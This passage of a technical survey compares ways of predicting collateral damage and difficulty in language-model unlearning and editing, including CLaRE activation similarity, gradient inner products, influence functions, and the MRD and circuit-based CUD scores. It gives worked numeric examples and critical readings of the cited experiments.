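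$$\text{CLaRE}(i,j) = \cos(h_i, h_j).$$

This method represents each fact by one hidden state from the model and compares facts by cosine similarity, as with text embeddings. The important choice is which token and layer to take the hidden state from. Baser and colleagues use the last token of the subject's name, such as the end of "Audrey Hepburn", and the last of the layers that matter most for recalling facts. Researchers find these layers by causal tracing, in which they swap a layer's activations for those from another input and measure how much the answer changes. The chosen layer was the ninth in Llama3 and GPT-J and the 18th in GPT2-XL.

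For each of these three models, they took 1,000 pairs of a fact to edit and a control fact. They edited the first fact with five techniques and measured two effects on the control fact, the overall shift in the logits and the change in the log probability of the original answer. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the effect and the pair's similarity before editing. For comparison, they did the same with gradient similarity, the cosine between the two facts' full gradients. The table gives the range over the five techniques.

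| Model | Effect measured by | CLaRE | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) | Logits | 0.85 to 0.92 | 0.54 to 0.56 |
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion) | Log probability | 0.75 to 0.82 | 0.53 to 0.56 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | Logits | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | Log probability | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.51 to 0.60 |
| Llama3 (8 billion) | Logits | 0.80 to 0.88 | 0.39 to 0.47 |
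| Llama3 (8 billion) | Log probability | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.31 to 0.47 |

CLaRE was better in every case, and it takes less computation because it needs only a forward pass through the lower part of the model, while gradient similarity requires a complete forward and backward pass. On average over seven models, CLaRE was 2.74 times faster and used about a third of the peak memory. For Llama3, storing the vector for one fact takes about 16 kilobytes, compared with 32 gigabytes for a full gradient. Baser and colleagues could therefore compare all 11,427 facts in their collection with one another, about 65 million pairs.

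In GPT-J, a statement about Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. Baser and colleagues say the statement "affects" these facts, but they predicted this from the similarity score and nobody measured it after an edit. They suggest using clusters of similar facts to choose what to protect during an edit. In one cluster of 1,149 facts, 87.9% of the links joined facts about different subjects, so a developer who protected only facts about the edited person would have missed those links.

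The correlations are probably higher than a developer would see in practice. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of effect sizes, which makes any correlation look stronger than it would among randomly chosen pairs, most of which may barely affect each other. The paper also gives two sets of figures for what should be the same measurement. For Llama3, the correlations with the logit shift are 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results but 0.62 to 0.71 in the comparison of layers. Even the lower figures are higher than those for gradient similarity. Both measures of effect count change in either direction, so an edit that made the model more confident in a correct answer would count as a side effect.

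The main reservation is that Baser and colleagues tested CLaRE on edits to single facts, not on unlearning. Editing suits CLaRE unusually well. Techniques such as ROME and MEMIT change the weights in the layers that causal tracing picks out, so that the activations for a particular subject produce a new answer. Another subject with similar activations in those layers will trigger part of the same change, and CLaRE measures this similarity almost directly. Unlearning usually trains on whole texts over many steps and often changes every layer. These differences could matter a great deal, because the similarity of text representations was almost useless for predicting forgetting in Jin and Ren's work on ordinary fine-tuning.

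If CLaRE carries over, RMU is a natural method to try it on first, because RMU also acts at one chosen layer. A passage about virology has no single subject, so a developer would need a replacement for the subject's last token. They could average over all tokens, as Wybitul and colleagues did, or use the last token of the passage, as Patil and colleagues did with questions. Comparing every evaluation text with every forget text would take one forward pass per text. Most of the compute would go to the unlearning runs needed to test whether the similarities predict collateral damage.

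## Estimating damage from gradients

If two texts have similar hidden states, an unlearning step on one also changes the model's output on the other. The similarity doesn't show whether the change is harmful, because it could also make the right answer more likely. The gradient of a loss gives, for every weight in the model, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. With the gradients for a forget set and an evaluation set, a developer can estimate whether one small unlearning step will raise or lower the loss on the evaluation set, and by how much.

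### The effect of one step

Let $g_f$ and $g_e$ be the gradients of the average loss on the forget set and on the evaluation set, both taken at the original weights $\theta$. A GA step of size $\eta$ moves the weights to $\theta' = \theta + \eta g_f$. When the weights move a short way, a loss changes by about the inner product of its gradient and the move, so

$$L_e(\theta') - L_e(\theta) \approx \eta\, g_e \cdot g_f.$$

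A positive product means the step does damage, and a negative one means it helps. For one token and one layer, the product equals the inner product of the two hidden states times the inner product of the two output gradients, and the second factor determines whether the movement hurts.

Suppose a model has two weights, the forget gradient is (3, 1) and $\eta$ is 0.01.

| Evaluation set | Gradient | Product with forget gradient | Predicted rise in loss | Cosine |
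|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 5 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| B | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.71 |
| C | (2, −1) | 5 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

All three sets have the same cosine, but the predicted damage to B is a tenth of that to each of the other two. Cosine ignores gradient length, so it misleads when the evaluation sets' gradients differ in length. A set has a short gradient if the model already predicts its texts almost perfectly, or if the gradients of its passages cancel out in the average. In the linear regression that Dolgova and Stich solved, cosine is a safe substitute only when all the vectors have the same length. A developer comparing several forget sets also needs the length of each forget gradient.

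The same approximation gives the collateral damage ratio, in which the step size cancels out. The step raises the forget loss by $\eta\, g_f \cdot g_f$, here 0.1, so the ratio is 0.5 for A and C and 0.05 for B.

### Adding the retain set

With a retain term of weight $\lambda$, each step also moves downhill on the retain loss, whose gradient is $g_r$. The predicted change becomes

$$\eta\,(g_e \cdot g_f - \lambda\, g_e \cdot g_r).$$

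Let the retain gradient be (0, 2) and $\lambda$ be 1. The predicted rise for A shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01, because A's gradient points partly the same way as the retain gradient. The predicted rise for C grows from 0.05 to 0.07. The loss on the retain set falls by 0.02, so a developer who watched only that loss would see no sign of damage.

This formula works when the retain term is the ordinary training loss. A KL penalty and RMU's penalty on activation drift both start at zero with zero gradient, because the new model is still identical to the original. A first-order estimate at the original weights therefore assigns these terms no effect, although they may have a large effect once the weights have moved.

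A further use of the retain gradient is to ask whether *any* small step could spare the retain set. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, look for the step of length at most $R$ that does the least harm to the retain set while raising the forget loss by at least $Q$. They use the product $g_r \cdot g_f$ as a measure of hardness and show that harm is unavoidable when it exceeds

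$$\lVert g_r\rVert\,\lVert g_f\rVert\,\sqrt{1 - \frac{Q^2}{R^2\lVert g_f\rVert^2}}.$$

A step of length $R$ can increase the forget loss by at most $R\lVert g_f\rVert$. If the developer requires half of that increase, a step can avoid harming the retain set only if the cosine between the forget and retain gradients is at most 0.87. If the developer requires 90%, the limit drops to 0.44. At a cosine of 0.71, a step can meet the 50% requirement without harming the retain set, but not the 90% requirement.

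Chen and colleagues present the threshold as a warning available to a model's owner before unlearning. However, the threshold applies to the best possible step, while plain GA harms the retain set whenever the product is positive. It also covers only the retain set, not knowledge outside it. In their image experiments, the product rose during unlearning, and runs that began below the threshold later crossed it.

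### GradSim, an indicator from model editing

Gradient comparison entered this literature through work on edits that spread too little. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, wanted to know why a model that has learned a new fact often fails to update what follows from it. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model should also change the language it thinks he speaks. Their indicator, GradSim, compares the original fact $x$ with a related fact $y$:

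$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big),$$

where $q$ is a question, $a$ its answer and $P_\theta$ the probability the model assigns to the answer. (Using the loss instead of the probability would give the same cosine for a single pair of facts, since it only rescales the two gradients.)

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B with ROME and MEMIT, and measured how far the related answers moved towards their new correct values. The Pearson correlation with GradSim reached 0.85. The points fell into two clusters, which they attributed to successful and failed edits, so the gap between the clusters may account for much of the correlation. GradSim was also consistent with some of the failures. The edited models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients of the original and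 negated statements were very similar. When the researchers edited a fact in one language and asked about it in another, the answer rarely changed, and the gradient similarities were mostly near zero.

Two of the six question types in Qin and colleagues' benchmark concern facts that an edit should leave alone. On these, they report in their appendix, GradSim had no significant correlation with the change in the answer's probability. They interpret this as a sign that GradSim is specific to knowledge that ought to change, but it also suggests that GradSim may not help a developer predict which unrelated facts will be damaged. Baser and colleagues later found moderate correlations between GradSim and side effects on control facts, though these were weaker than CLaRE's.

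Gradients may predict damage better for unlearning than for editing, because gradient ascent (GA) moves the weights along the gradient of the old fact, at least for the first step. An edit pushes the model towards a new answer, so it moves the weights in a different direction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UIPE*, applied the idea to unlearning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on facts about 12 invented people, pairing each target fact with a related one, and then ran GA on the targets alone. The model also forgot many of the related facts, until the effect levelled off late in the run. Citing Qin and colleagues, they attribute the spillover to similar gradients. They argue that this similarity is no longer meaningful once the model has forgotten the target, because the original gradient no longer describes how the model stores it. They wanted the spillover, since a model can use related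 facts to work out a forgotten one, but the same mechanism would also damage knowledge the model should keep.

### Asking a model to forget what it never knew

A forget set may contain facts that the model never learned. Someone who asks for their personal data to be deleted can list everything they want gone, but they can't see which items the model has memorised. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Confess What You Know* that including items the model hasn't memorised does harm.

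They chose 20 of TOFU's 200 fictitious authors as targets. For each target they split 15 questions into three groups of five:

- facts that the model learned and that the request covers
- facts that the model learned but that the request leaves out
- facts that the model never saw but that the request includes

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the first two groups and on a retain set of all the questions about the other 180 authors. They then ran GA for 60 steps, once on the 100 learned facts in the request and once on those plus the 100 unseen ones. Each cell below shows the probability of the correct answer, followed by the ROUGE-L overlap with that answer.

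| Material | Before | Learned facts only | Learned and unseen facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, requested | 0.995 / 0.990 | 0.312 / 0.424 | 0.292 / 0.402 |
| Learned, left out | 0.996 / 0.986 | 0.624 / 0.631 | 0.382 / 0.609 |
| Retain set | 0.995 / 0.991 | 0.658 / 0.640 | 0.412 / 0.609 |
| Real authors | 0.058 / 0.886 | 0.063 / 0.776 | 0.004 / 0.750 |

The probability on the retain set ended at 0.412 when the request included the unseen facts and at 0.658 when it didn't. This difference did not arise because the model forgot more of the requested facts. After 48 steps, the probability on the requested facts was 0.350 with the larger request and 0.327 with the smaller one, while the probability on the retain set was 0.435 with the larger request and 0.669 with the smaller one.

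The extra harm was much smaller when measured by ROUGE-L. The two runs differed by only 0.031 on the retain set. On real authors, the probability fell to a fifteenth of its starting value, but ROUGE-L ended only 0.026 below the run without unseen facts. Most of the extra harm was evidently to the probability of the exact wording, and the answers the model wrote were nearly as good in both runs.

Kim and colleagues explain the harm by splitting the forget gradient. It is an average over the request, so with $g_L$ for the learned facts and $g_N$ for the unseen ones, the predicted change in the retain loss is

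$$\eta\left(\tfrac12\, g_L \cdot g_r + \tfrac12\, g_N \cdot g_r\right).$$

They recomputed both products at every step and found that the second was far larger. They think this is because a gradient on a memorised fact acts on whatever stores that fact, while a gradient on an unseen fact has no such target and overlaps with everything.

Gradient length probably contributes as well. The gradient of a token's loss starts from the model's error on that token, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave it. A memorised token given a probability of 0.995 has an error of 0.005, while an unseen token given 0.1 has an error of 0.9, which is 180 times as large. GA's gradients would then be largest for the facts the model knows least. An inner product depends on both length and direction, so the curves can't separate the two explanations.

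#### Is the larger request to blame?

The second run's forget set was also twice as big as the first's, and Jang and colleagues found that a larger forget set can do more harm even when the model knows every example in it. Both runs took 60 steps, so the larger set made the training more varied but not longer. The right control would be a request to forget 200 learned facts. Kim and colleagues had enough facts for this, because the request left out exactly 100 learned ones, but they don't report such a run.

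This objection applies less to the gradient split, because it weights both halves of the request equally. The split supports the claim that the unseen facts did more of the harm within the second run. It remains unclear how much of the drop from 0.658 to 0.412 happened because the facts were unseen, and how much because there were more of them.

#### What step 0 would have predicted

A forecast can use only the gradients at step 0, before any training. Kim and colleagues plot the products as curves but give no numerical values for step 0. They describe the one-step formula as a guide to the sign and order of the effects, not to the whole run.

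The probabilities recorded during unlearning allow a rough check of how well an early reading would have predicted the damage. When they are converted to loss per token, the retain loss had risen after 12 steps by about 0.004 with the learned facts alone and by about 0.014 with the unseen facts added. At that rate, the rises after 60 steps would have been 0.02 and 0.07, but the actual rises were about 0.41 and 0.88. An early reading would have ranked the two requests correctly but underestimated the damage by a factor of 12 to 20. The learning rate may explain some of the gap, since developers often raise it gradually at the start, but it probably doesn't explain all of it.

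The problem is different for real authors, because the sign of the effect changed during the run. With the learned facts alone, the probability of correct answers about them first rose from 0.058 to 0.081 after 24 steps, then fell back to 0.063.

### From one step to a full run

In principle, one could add up the predicted changes over all the steps, but each term needs gradients at weights that don't exist until the run reaches them. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tracked the product, which they call the G-effect, along a run to understand unlearning methods, not to forecast their effects. A negative G-effect means harm. On Llama-2-7B and TOFU, the G-effect of GA on the forget set began near zero, fell to about −350,000, and returned towards zero by the end of roughly 60 steps. The curve for knowledge that should stay had a similar shape and scale,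 with the worst values between steps 20 and 40. A developer could have inferred almost nothing about the size of these later values from the value at the start.

They trace the plunge to the gradient of a log probability,

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

As gradient ascent drives $p$ down, $1/p$ grows, and training concentrates on tokens that the model has already forgotten. The gradients start near zero, presumably because the model in TOFU has just memorised every answer and its errors are tiny. A pretrained model assigns much lower probability to the tokens of an ordinary Wikipedia passage, so its gradients at step 0 should be larger and might be more informative.

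Curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes, is a second source of error. The next term in the approximation is $\frac12 \eta^2 g_f^\top H_e\, g_f$, where the matrix $H_e$ is the curvature of the evaluation loss. Suppose the curvature is 10 in every direction. In the two-weight example, this term adds 0.005 to each prediction, which raises the figure for set A by 10% and doubles the figure for set B. If the forget gradient stayed the same for 60 steps, the first-order terms would grow to 3 for A and 0.3 for B. The curvature term would reach 18 for both, because it grows with the square of the distance. The totals would be 21 and 18.3, so the tenfold difference between A and B would shrink to about 15%.

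Chen and colleagues argue that curvature is negligible. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a maximum curvature of 200, they bound the error at 1% of the linear term. The bound is correct for the case they derive, which is the effect of a step on the same example used to compute it. There, the linear term contains the full squared length of the gradient. For another text, the linear term may be close to zero because the text's gradient is short or nearly at right angles to the forget gradient. In that case, no such bound holds. Most of the knowledge a developer wants to protect is probably of this kind.

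The formula also assumes plain gradient steps, but developers nearly always train language models with Adam or a variant of it. Adam rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size, so its first step moves all weights by about the same amount, each in the direction of its gradient's sign. For the forget gradient (3, 1), that direction is (1, 1). The predicted rises for sets A and C, which were both 0.05, become 0.03 and 0.01. A developer can correct the estimate for the first step, but later steps depend on the gradients during the run.

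Finally, the estimate depends on the unlearning objective. For a method other than GA, the developer replaces $g_f$ with the direction of that method's first weight update. NPO's weighting factor is exactly 1 at the start, so its first step is the same as GA's. A score from the original model's gradients is therefore identical for the two methods, even though GA raised perplexity far more than NPO did in the runs by Su and colleagues. For RMU, the developer needs the gradient of the loss that pushes activations towards a random direction, and only in the few layers that RMU updates.

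### Influence functions

Influence functions bring in curvature from the outset. They estimate how the weights would differ if the model had trained without certain examples. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, give the formula in a summary of unlearning methods. For removing one of $n$ training examples with gradient $g$, it is

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g,$$

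where $H$ is the curvature matrix of the training loss. (They print it with a minus sign, which is the version for giving an example *more* weight.) The loss on an evaluation set then changes by about $\frac1n\, g_e^\top H^{-1} g$.

Multiplying the forget gradient by $H^{-1}$ lets the weights move further in directions where the training loss is flat. In the two-weight example, suppose the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The forget gradient (3, 1) then becomes (0.3, 1). Its dot product with set A's gradient is 2.3 and with set C's is −0.4, so the removal would hurt A and slightly help C, although the two dot products were equal without $H^{-1}$.

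However, this formula predicts the effect of retraining, not of GA or NPO. It estimates the performance loss that even a perfect removal would cause, which a developer can subtract from the total to count only the rest as collateral damage. It can't predict how badly a particular unlearning run will overshoot. The formula also assumes that training had reached a minimum of the training loss, which is doubtful for a large language model. For a model with eight billion weights, $H$ would have eight billion rows and columns, so researchers replace it with a structured approximation.

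### What gradients cost

A full gradient for a model of Llama3's size takes up 32 gigabytes, in addition to the model itself. This is manageable for one forget set. The developer stores the forget gradient, computes the gradient of one evaluation set at a time, takes the product of the two and discards the evaluation gradient. The product is also a sum over layers, so different devices can each handle a few layers, as in Chen and colleagues' algorithm. Comparing single facts with each other is much less manageable, because storing gradients for all the facts in Baser and colleagues' collection would take about 366 terabytes.

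When there are many evaluation sets, the developer can estimate the inner products without computing a separate gradient for each set. The developer computes the forget gradient once, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, and uses forward passes to measure how much the loss changes on each evaluation text. Dividing that change by the distance gives approximately the inner product. The move has to be small enough for the first-order approximation to hold and large enough not to be lost to rounding, so the weights need 32-bit precision. This technically runs a very small part of unlearning, but much less than a trial run would.

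### Gradients before unlearning, damage after it

No study appears to have taken gradients from the original model, run unlearning to the end on many forget sets, and correlated the gradients with the resulting damage. The literature is young and scattered, so one may exist. Three experiments come close to this design.

Kim and colleagues compared forget sets that a developer could build without the original training data. For their own method, CONFS, they ask the model to list everything it remembers about a person, break the list into single facts, and keep the ones it repeats consistently. For FreeRecall-QA, a language model freely recalls questions and answers. The RWKU-style set comes from an earlier benchmark's prompts. They computed the cosine between the unseen facts in each set and the retain set on the model before unlearning. The table shows these cosines with their results after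 full runs, and adds the original TOFU forget set.

| Forget set | Questions | Facts outside the original set | Cosine with retain gradient | Reported rise in retain loss | Retain probability after GA | Retain probability after NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 400 | none | – | – | 0.331 | 0.353 |
| FreeRecall-QA | 392 | 91% | 0.84 | 3.53 | 0.527 | 0.454 |
| RWKU-style | 4,000 | 68% | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.368 | 0.580 |
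| CONFS | 300 | 54% | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.621 | 0.681 |

Ranking the three constructed sets by cosine gives the same order as ranking them by the reported rise in retain loss. But that rise is very unlikely to come from a full run. Kim and colleagues define the loss as a sum over all the tokens of an answer, so a rise of 3.53 corresponds to a retain probability of about 0.91, far above FreeRecall-QA's final 0.527. After full runs, the cosine order still matches the order of damage for NPO but not for GA, where the RWKU-style set did the most damage. That set is ten times as large as the others, so if each run made the same number of passes over its data, training on it took ten times as many steps, which a gradient at step 0 cannot reflect.

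The first row shows that the share of unseen facts is clearly not the main factor determining damage here. The original forget set contains no unseen facts, yet it damaged the retain set more than any other forget set did under both methods. FreeRecall-QA is almost the same size and consists mostly of facts outside the original set, but it did less damage. The original set also made the model forget more, and its questions have the same style as the retain questions. Either difference could explain why it did the most damage.

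Liang and Li compared image classifiers before and after *grokking*, the point at which a network suddenly begins to generalise, long after memorising its training data. In a ResNet, the cosine between forget and retain gradients was 0.999 before grokking and 0.426 after it. They then used GA to unlearn 15% of the pictures in two classes. Test accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points in the earlier network and 0.3 in the grokked one, consistent with its lower cosine. But accuracy on retained pictures fell more in the grokked network, by 19.0 points compared with 4.0 in the earlier one. The grokked network had started from a perfect score and also forgot more, which confounds the comparison, and the result rests on two checkpoints.

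Chen and colleagues varied the overlap between the forget and retain pictures in five steps. The gradient product had a correlation of 0.99 with the overlap, and unlearning gave worse results as the overlap grew, both with their own algorithm and with others. On Llama-2-7B, the average product rose from 0.00040 to 0.00061 when the retain set included paraphrases of the forget set. They correlated the product with the overlap they had built into the data, but a developer with two fixed sets of text needs to know how it correlates with damage.

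Su and colleagues' data would allow a proper test, because they have already measured the damage for 100 forget sets on 100 evaluation sets. Someone with their texts and the two original models could compute 100 forget gradients per model, take a tiny step along each, and compare the changes in loss with the published damage, without any new unlearning runs. Jin and Ren found a near-zero correlation for gradient similarity in ordinary fine-tuning, which is a reason not to expect too much, but averages over 50 passages may well be easier to predict than Jin and Ren's single documents.

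## Scores for how hard a forget set is to remove

The damage from an unlearning run depends on what each step does and how many steps the model needs before it forgets. Some forget sets take far more steps than others. Researchers call this resistance to removal "unlearning difficulty" and have proposed several scores that estimate it from the original model. A difficulty score doesn't necessarily measure collateral damage, although papers on the subject often treat the two as the same.

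### Why resistance and damage can come apart

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* that examples that are hard to unlearn need larger and more frequent updates, which can harm the model's other abilities. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) suggests the same may be true of strongly memorised examples.

The first-order estimate for GA, with forget gradient $g_f$, evaluation gradient $g_e$ and step size $\eta$, shows what the argument leaves out. If the gradients stayed constant, raising the forget loss by $Q$ would take

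$$\frac{Q}{\eta\lVert g_f\rVert^2}\ \text{steps and do damage of}\ \ Q\,\frac{g_e \cdot g_f}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}.$$

Take an evaluation gradient of (0, 2), a step size of 0.01 and a required rise of 1.

| Forget set | Gradient | Steps needed | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | (3, 1) | 10 | 0.2 |
| Hard, unrelated to the evaluation set | (1, 0) | 100 | 0 |
| Hard, related to the evaluation set | (0.6, 0.8) | 100 | 1.6 |

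Each hard set takes ten times as many steps to remove as the easy one. Removing one of them does no damage, while removing the other does eight times as much as removing the easy set. Difficulty multiplies the damage done by each step, so it affects the total only when the steps do damage.

Conversely, facts the model never learned need no removal, but including them in a forget set can still cause collateral damage.

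### Memorisation

The oldest candidate for a difficulty score is memorisation. Zhao and colleagues took their definition from earlier work on image classifiers:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i].$$

If 95% of models trained on a picture label it correctly, and 30% of models trained without it do, the picture's score is the difference, 0.65. Typical pictures score near zero because a model can label them correctly after training on similar pictures, while odd or mislabelled pictures score high.

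The forget sets each held 3,000 training pictures, taken from the bottom, middle and top of a ranking by memorisation score. Most unlearning methods did worse the more memorised the set was. Methods that train the model on wrong labels did better on more memorised sets, because they pushed accuracy on typical pictures below that of a retrained model.

The result is weak evidence about collateral damage, because Zhao and colleagues used the same combined score as in their entanglement experiment. A gap of 10 percentage points on the forgotten pictures lowers that score as much as the same gap on test pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures alone differed greatly between the memorisation levels, so at least part of the trend reflects differences in forgetting. Entanglement was fairly high at all three levels, so a forget set of unmemorised examples can still be substantially entangled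 with the retain set.

Computing these scores for a language model would mean training it repeatedly with and without each example, which takes too much compute to be practical. For image classifiers, Zhao and colleagues found that a substitute based on the model's confidence gave the same pattern and took much less compute. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different substitute for language models, based on how close a forget example is to the retain set in embedding space. The paper supports this substitute by showing that its values have a distribution similar to that of memorisation scores. This is weak support, because two scores can have identical distributions and still rank the examples in opposite orders.

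*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) compared language models of different sizes. The larger models had memorised more of the target text before unlearning. After unlearning with either of two methods, models of all sizes had forgotten the text about equally well, and the larger ones had kept more of their other abilities. This shows that more memorisation doesn't always lead to more damage, but it doesn't prove that memorisation is harmless, because larger models differ in many other ways.

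### Sensitivity to noise

Feng and colleagues designed a score for language models that needs no retraining. They start from an analogy with human memory, in which long-term memories tend to survive minor brain injuries. They add small random noise $\delta$ to all the model's weights and measure how much the log probability $P_t$ of each token in a text changes:

$$\text{MRD}(x) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_\delta \sum_t \frac{P_t(\theta) - P_t(\theta+\delta)}{P_t(\theta)}\right|.$$

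Despite the name, a small memory removal difficulty (MRD) value means that the text withstands noise and should be hard to remove.

The formula averages the changes across noise draws before dropping the sign, but the published algorithm drops the signs before averaging. Suppose a text has two tokens with log probabilities of −1 and −2. One draw of noise lowers them to −1.1 and −2.1, for a total relative change of −0.15, and the opposite draw raises them to −0.9 and −1.9, for a total of +0.15. The formula gives 0 for these two draws, while the algorithm gives 0.15. When the noise is small, opposite draws nearly cancel in the formula, so it measures the curvature of the log probabilities, while the algorithm mostly measures how steep they are. If Feng and colleagues ran the algorithm as printed, a single backward pass would give nearly the same information as their 200 draws of noise per text.

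MRD tracked difficulty in a small test. Ten examples from TOFU and ten from WMDP were unlearned separately from a seven-billion-parameter model, and difficulty was measured as the number of updates the model needed to meet a fixed standard of forgetting. Examples with lower MRD took more updates, and the order was roughly the same for each unlearning method.

Feng and colleagues also found that frequent texts, and those to which the model already gave a high probability, had lower MRD than texts with complex sentences or rare words. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found typical examples easy to remove, but the two groups define success differently. A model retrained without a typical example would still get it right, so by Zhao and colleagues' standard there is hardly anything to remove. Feng and colleagues require the model's recall to fall below a threshold, which is hardest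 to achieve for common knowledge because so many other texts support it. A developer removing hazardous knowledge usually wants the model to stop answering, which is closer to Feng and colleagues' standard.

How often a text appears in training data tends to correlate with its other properties, so it is hard to know which of them makes it hard to unlearn. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) describes a design that separates these factors better. Researchers train models from scratch on invented biographies, unlearn people who appeared at different frequencies, and test the models with questions about those biographies. Measuring collateral damage would also require questions about people outside the forget set.

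Feng and colleagues came close to testing whether MRD scores are linked to damage. In a separate experiment, they unlearned five random selections of examples and stopped every run at the same threshold of forgetting. The resulting models still differed considerably in performance. NPO usually did better than GA with a retain term, but it did worse for some selections. Feng and colleagues attribute these differences to how hard the selections were to unlearn, but they did not compare them with the MRD scores.

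### Circuits

Cheng and colleagues look inside the model for what makes a forget set hard to remove. To compute their score, circuit-guided unlearning difficulty (CUD), they treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the output. Edges link each node to the later nodes that use its result. A circuit is the set of edges that matter most for one prediction.

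To measure how much an edge matters, one could swap activations as in causal tracing, using an altered sentence such as "the cat are sitting" instead of "the cat is sitting". With hundreds of thousands of edges, this would take far too many runs. Researchers therefore estimate the effect as

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \Delta a_u \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v},$$

where $\Delta a_u$ is the change in the activation at the start of the edge and the second factor is how fast the output measure $m$ responds at its end. A more accurate version averages the second factor over several points between the altered sentence and the original.

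The score then takes three steps:

1. Search for subsets of the forget set that still have a low loss after unlearning (hard) or end up with a high one (easy). Repeat the search with five random seeds and keep only the examples that turn up every time.
2. Extract one circuit for the easy group and one for the hard group from the original model.
3. Extract the circuit of each new example and compute its similarity to the easy circuit, $s_E$, and to the hard one, $s_H$.

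The result is

$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)},$$

which runs from 0 for easy to 1 for hard. As a small example, take a model with six edges. The easy circuit uses the first three, the hard circuit uses the last three, and a new example uses the first, second and fourth. It shares two of its three edges with the easy circuit and one with the hard circuit, so the cosine similarities are 0.67 and 0.33. Its score is 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.67) = 0.33, which makes it fairly easy.

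An example equally similar to both reference circuits scores 0.5, whether those similarities are high or low. A developer should therefore check both similarities as well as the score, particularly for texts unlike those used to find the circuits.

In TOFU, the circuits of easy examples relied more on connections between early MLP blocks, while the circuits of hard examples relied more on later connections that feed the output. The score had almost no correlation with the length of the text (−0.02). Cheng and colleagues then used the score to assemble an easy and a hard forget set, and unlearned each from Llama-3.2-1B with the same settings as TOFU's default forget set. The table gives the averages over GA with a retain term, NPO, SimNPO (a variant of NPO) and UNDIAL. (The paper's text mentions five methods, but the averages match these four.) Forgetting is 100 minus the overlap with the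 correct answers. The last column, calculated from the others, is the points lost on the retain set divided by the points gained in forgetting.

| Forget set | Forgetting | Retain performance | General knowledge | Retain loss per point of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 22.0 | 79.3 | 81.2 | – |
| Easy | 61.1 | 68.0 | 75.3 | 0.29 |
| Default | 57.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 | 0.35 |
| Hard | 43.7 | 64.3 | 73.1 | 0.69 |

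Unlearning the hard set produced 14.1 points less forgetting than unlearning the default set, and left retain performance and general knowledge 2.4 points lower each. The score clearly separates easy targets from hard ones, and the hard ones came with somewhat more damage.

The extra damage is probably not due to longer training, because the settings were the same for all the sets. Cheng and colleagues suggest that hard examples are more entangled with other knowledge, which would make each training step more harmful. If so, the 2.4 points understate the problem, since a developer would have to keep training on the hard set to reach the forgetting achieved on the default one. The last column also fits this explanation, as it shows about twice as much damage per point of forgetting for the hard set. But that comparison is rough, because damage seldom grows in proportion to forgetting and the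 figures rely on the assumption that all three sets started at 22.0. Cheng and colleagues did not run the proper control, which is to compare damage at equal forgetting, as Wybitul and colleagues did in their experiment on entanglement.

TOFU's retain set is everything outside the forget set, so changing the forget set presumably also changed the questions used to measure the damage.

The results for individual methods do not fit well with the idea of a common cause. With GA and a retain term, the hard set lowered forgetting by 10.2 points and retain performance by 4.8. With SimNPO, it lowered forgetting by 17.6 points and retain performance by only 0.9. The choice of method also affected retain performance far more than the choice of set did. On the default set, it was 78.3 with GA and a retain term, and 56.0 with SimNPO.

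Cheng and colleagues found a much larger effect on film recommendations, where the hard set lowered retain performance by 15.9 points. But the default scores for retain performance and general knowledge are identical for GPT2 and Llama3, so these figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

#### What the reference circuits cost

CUD needs reference circuits before it can replace trial runs, and building them took about an hour for 10% of TOFU (400 questions). Liu and colleagues report a complete unlearning run on 5% of TOFU in under five minutes, with a model several times larger. The hardware may have differed, but for a single request it is surely quicker to run the unlearning and test the result.

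Reusing the circuits would change this. Cheng and colleagues scored all the questions in TOFU, so the circuits can at least be applied to more questions of the same kind. It is an open question whether circuits from questions about fictitious authors can help score questions about virology.

The two scores for language models are also negatively correlated. Cheng and colleagues converted MRD so that higher meant harder, and found a correlation of −0.27 with CUD across TOFU. They conclude that the scores capture different notions of difficulty. That may be true, but both are supposed to predict which examples resist removal, and two good predictors of the same outcome should agree at least loosely. Either one of them fails in this setting or resistance depends heavily on the model and on the standard used to judge forgetting.

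### Connected facts and what leaks

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, first released in October 2025, introduces a framework called SKEB that estimates something closely related to difficulty, the chance that a fact leaks after unlearning. Its researchers drew a graph of the entities in the Harry Potter books, with links between those that occur together, and another for US senators from 2000 to 2010. They computed nine measures of how well connected the entities in a question are. The most useful one is

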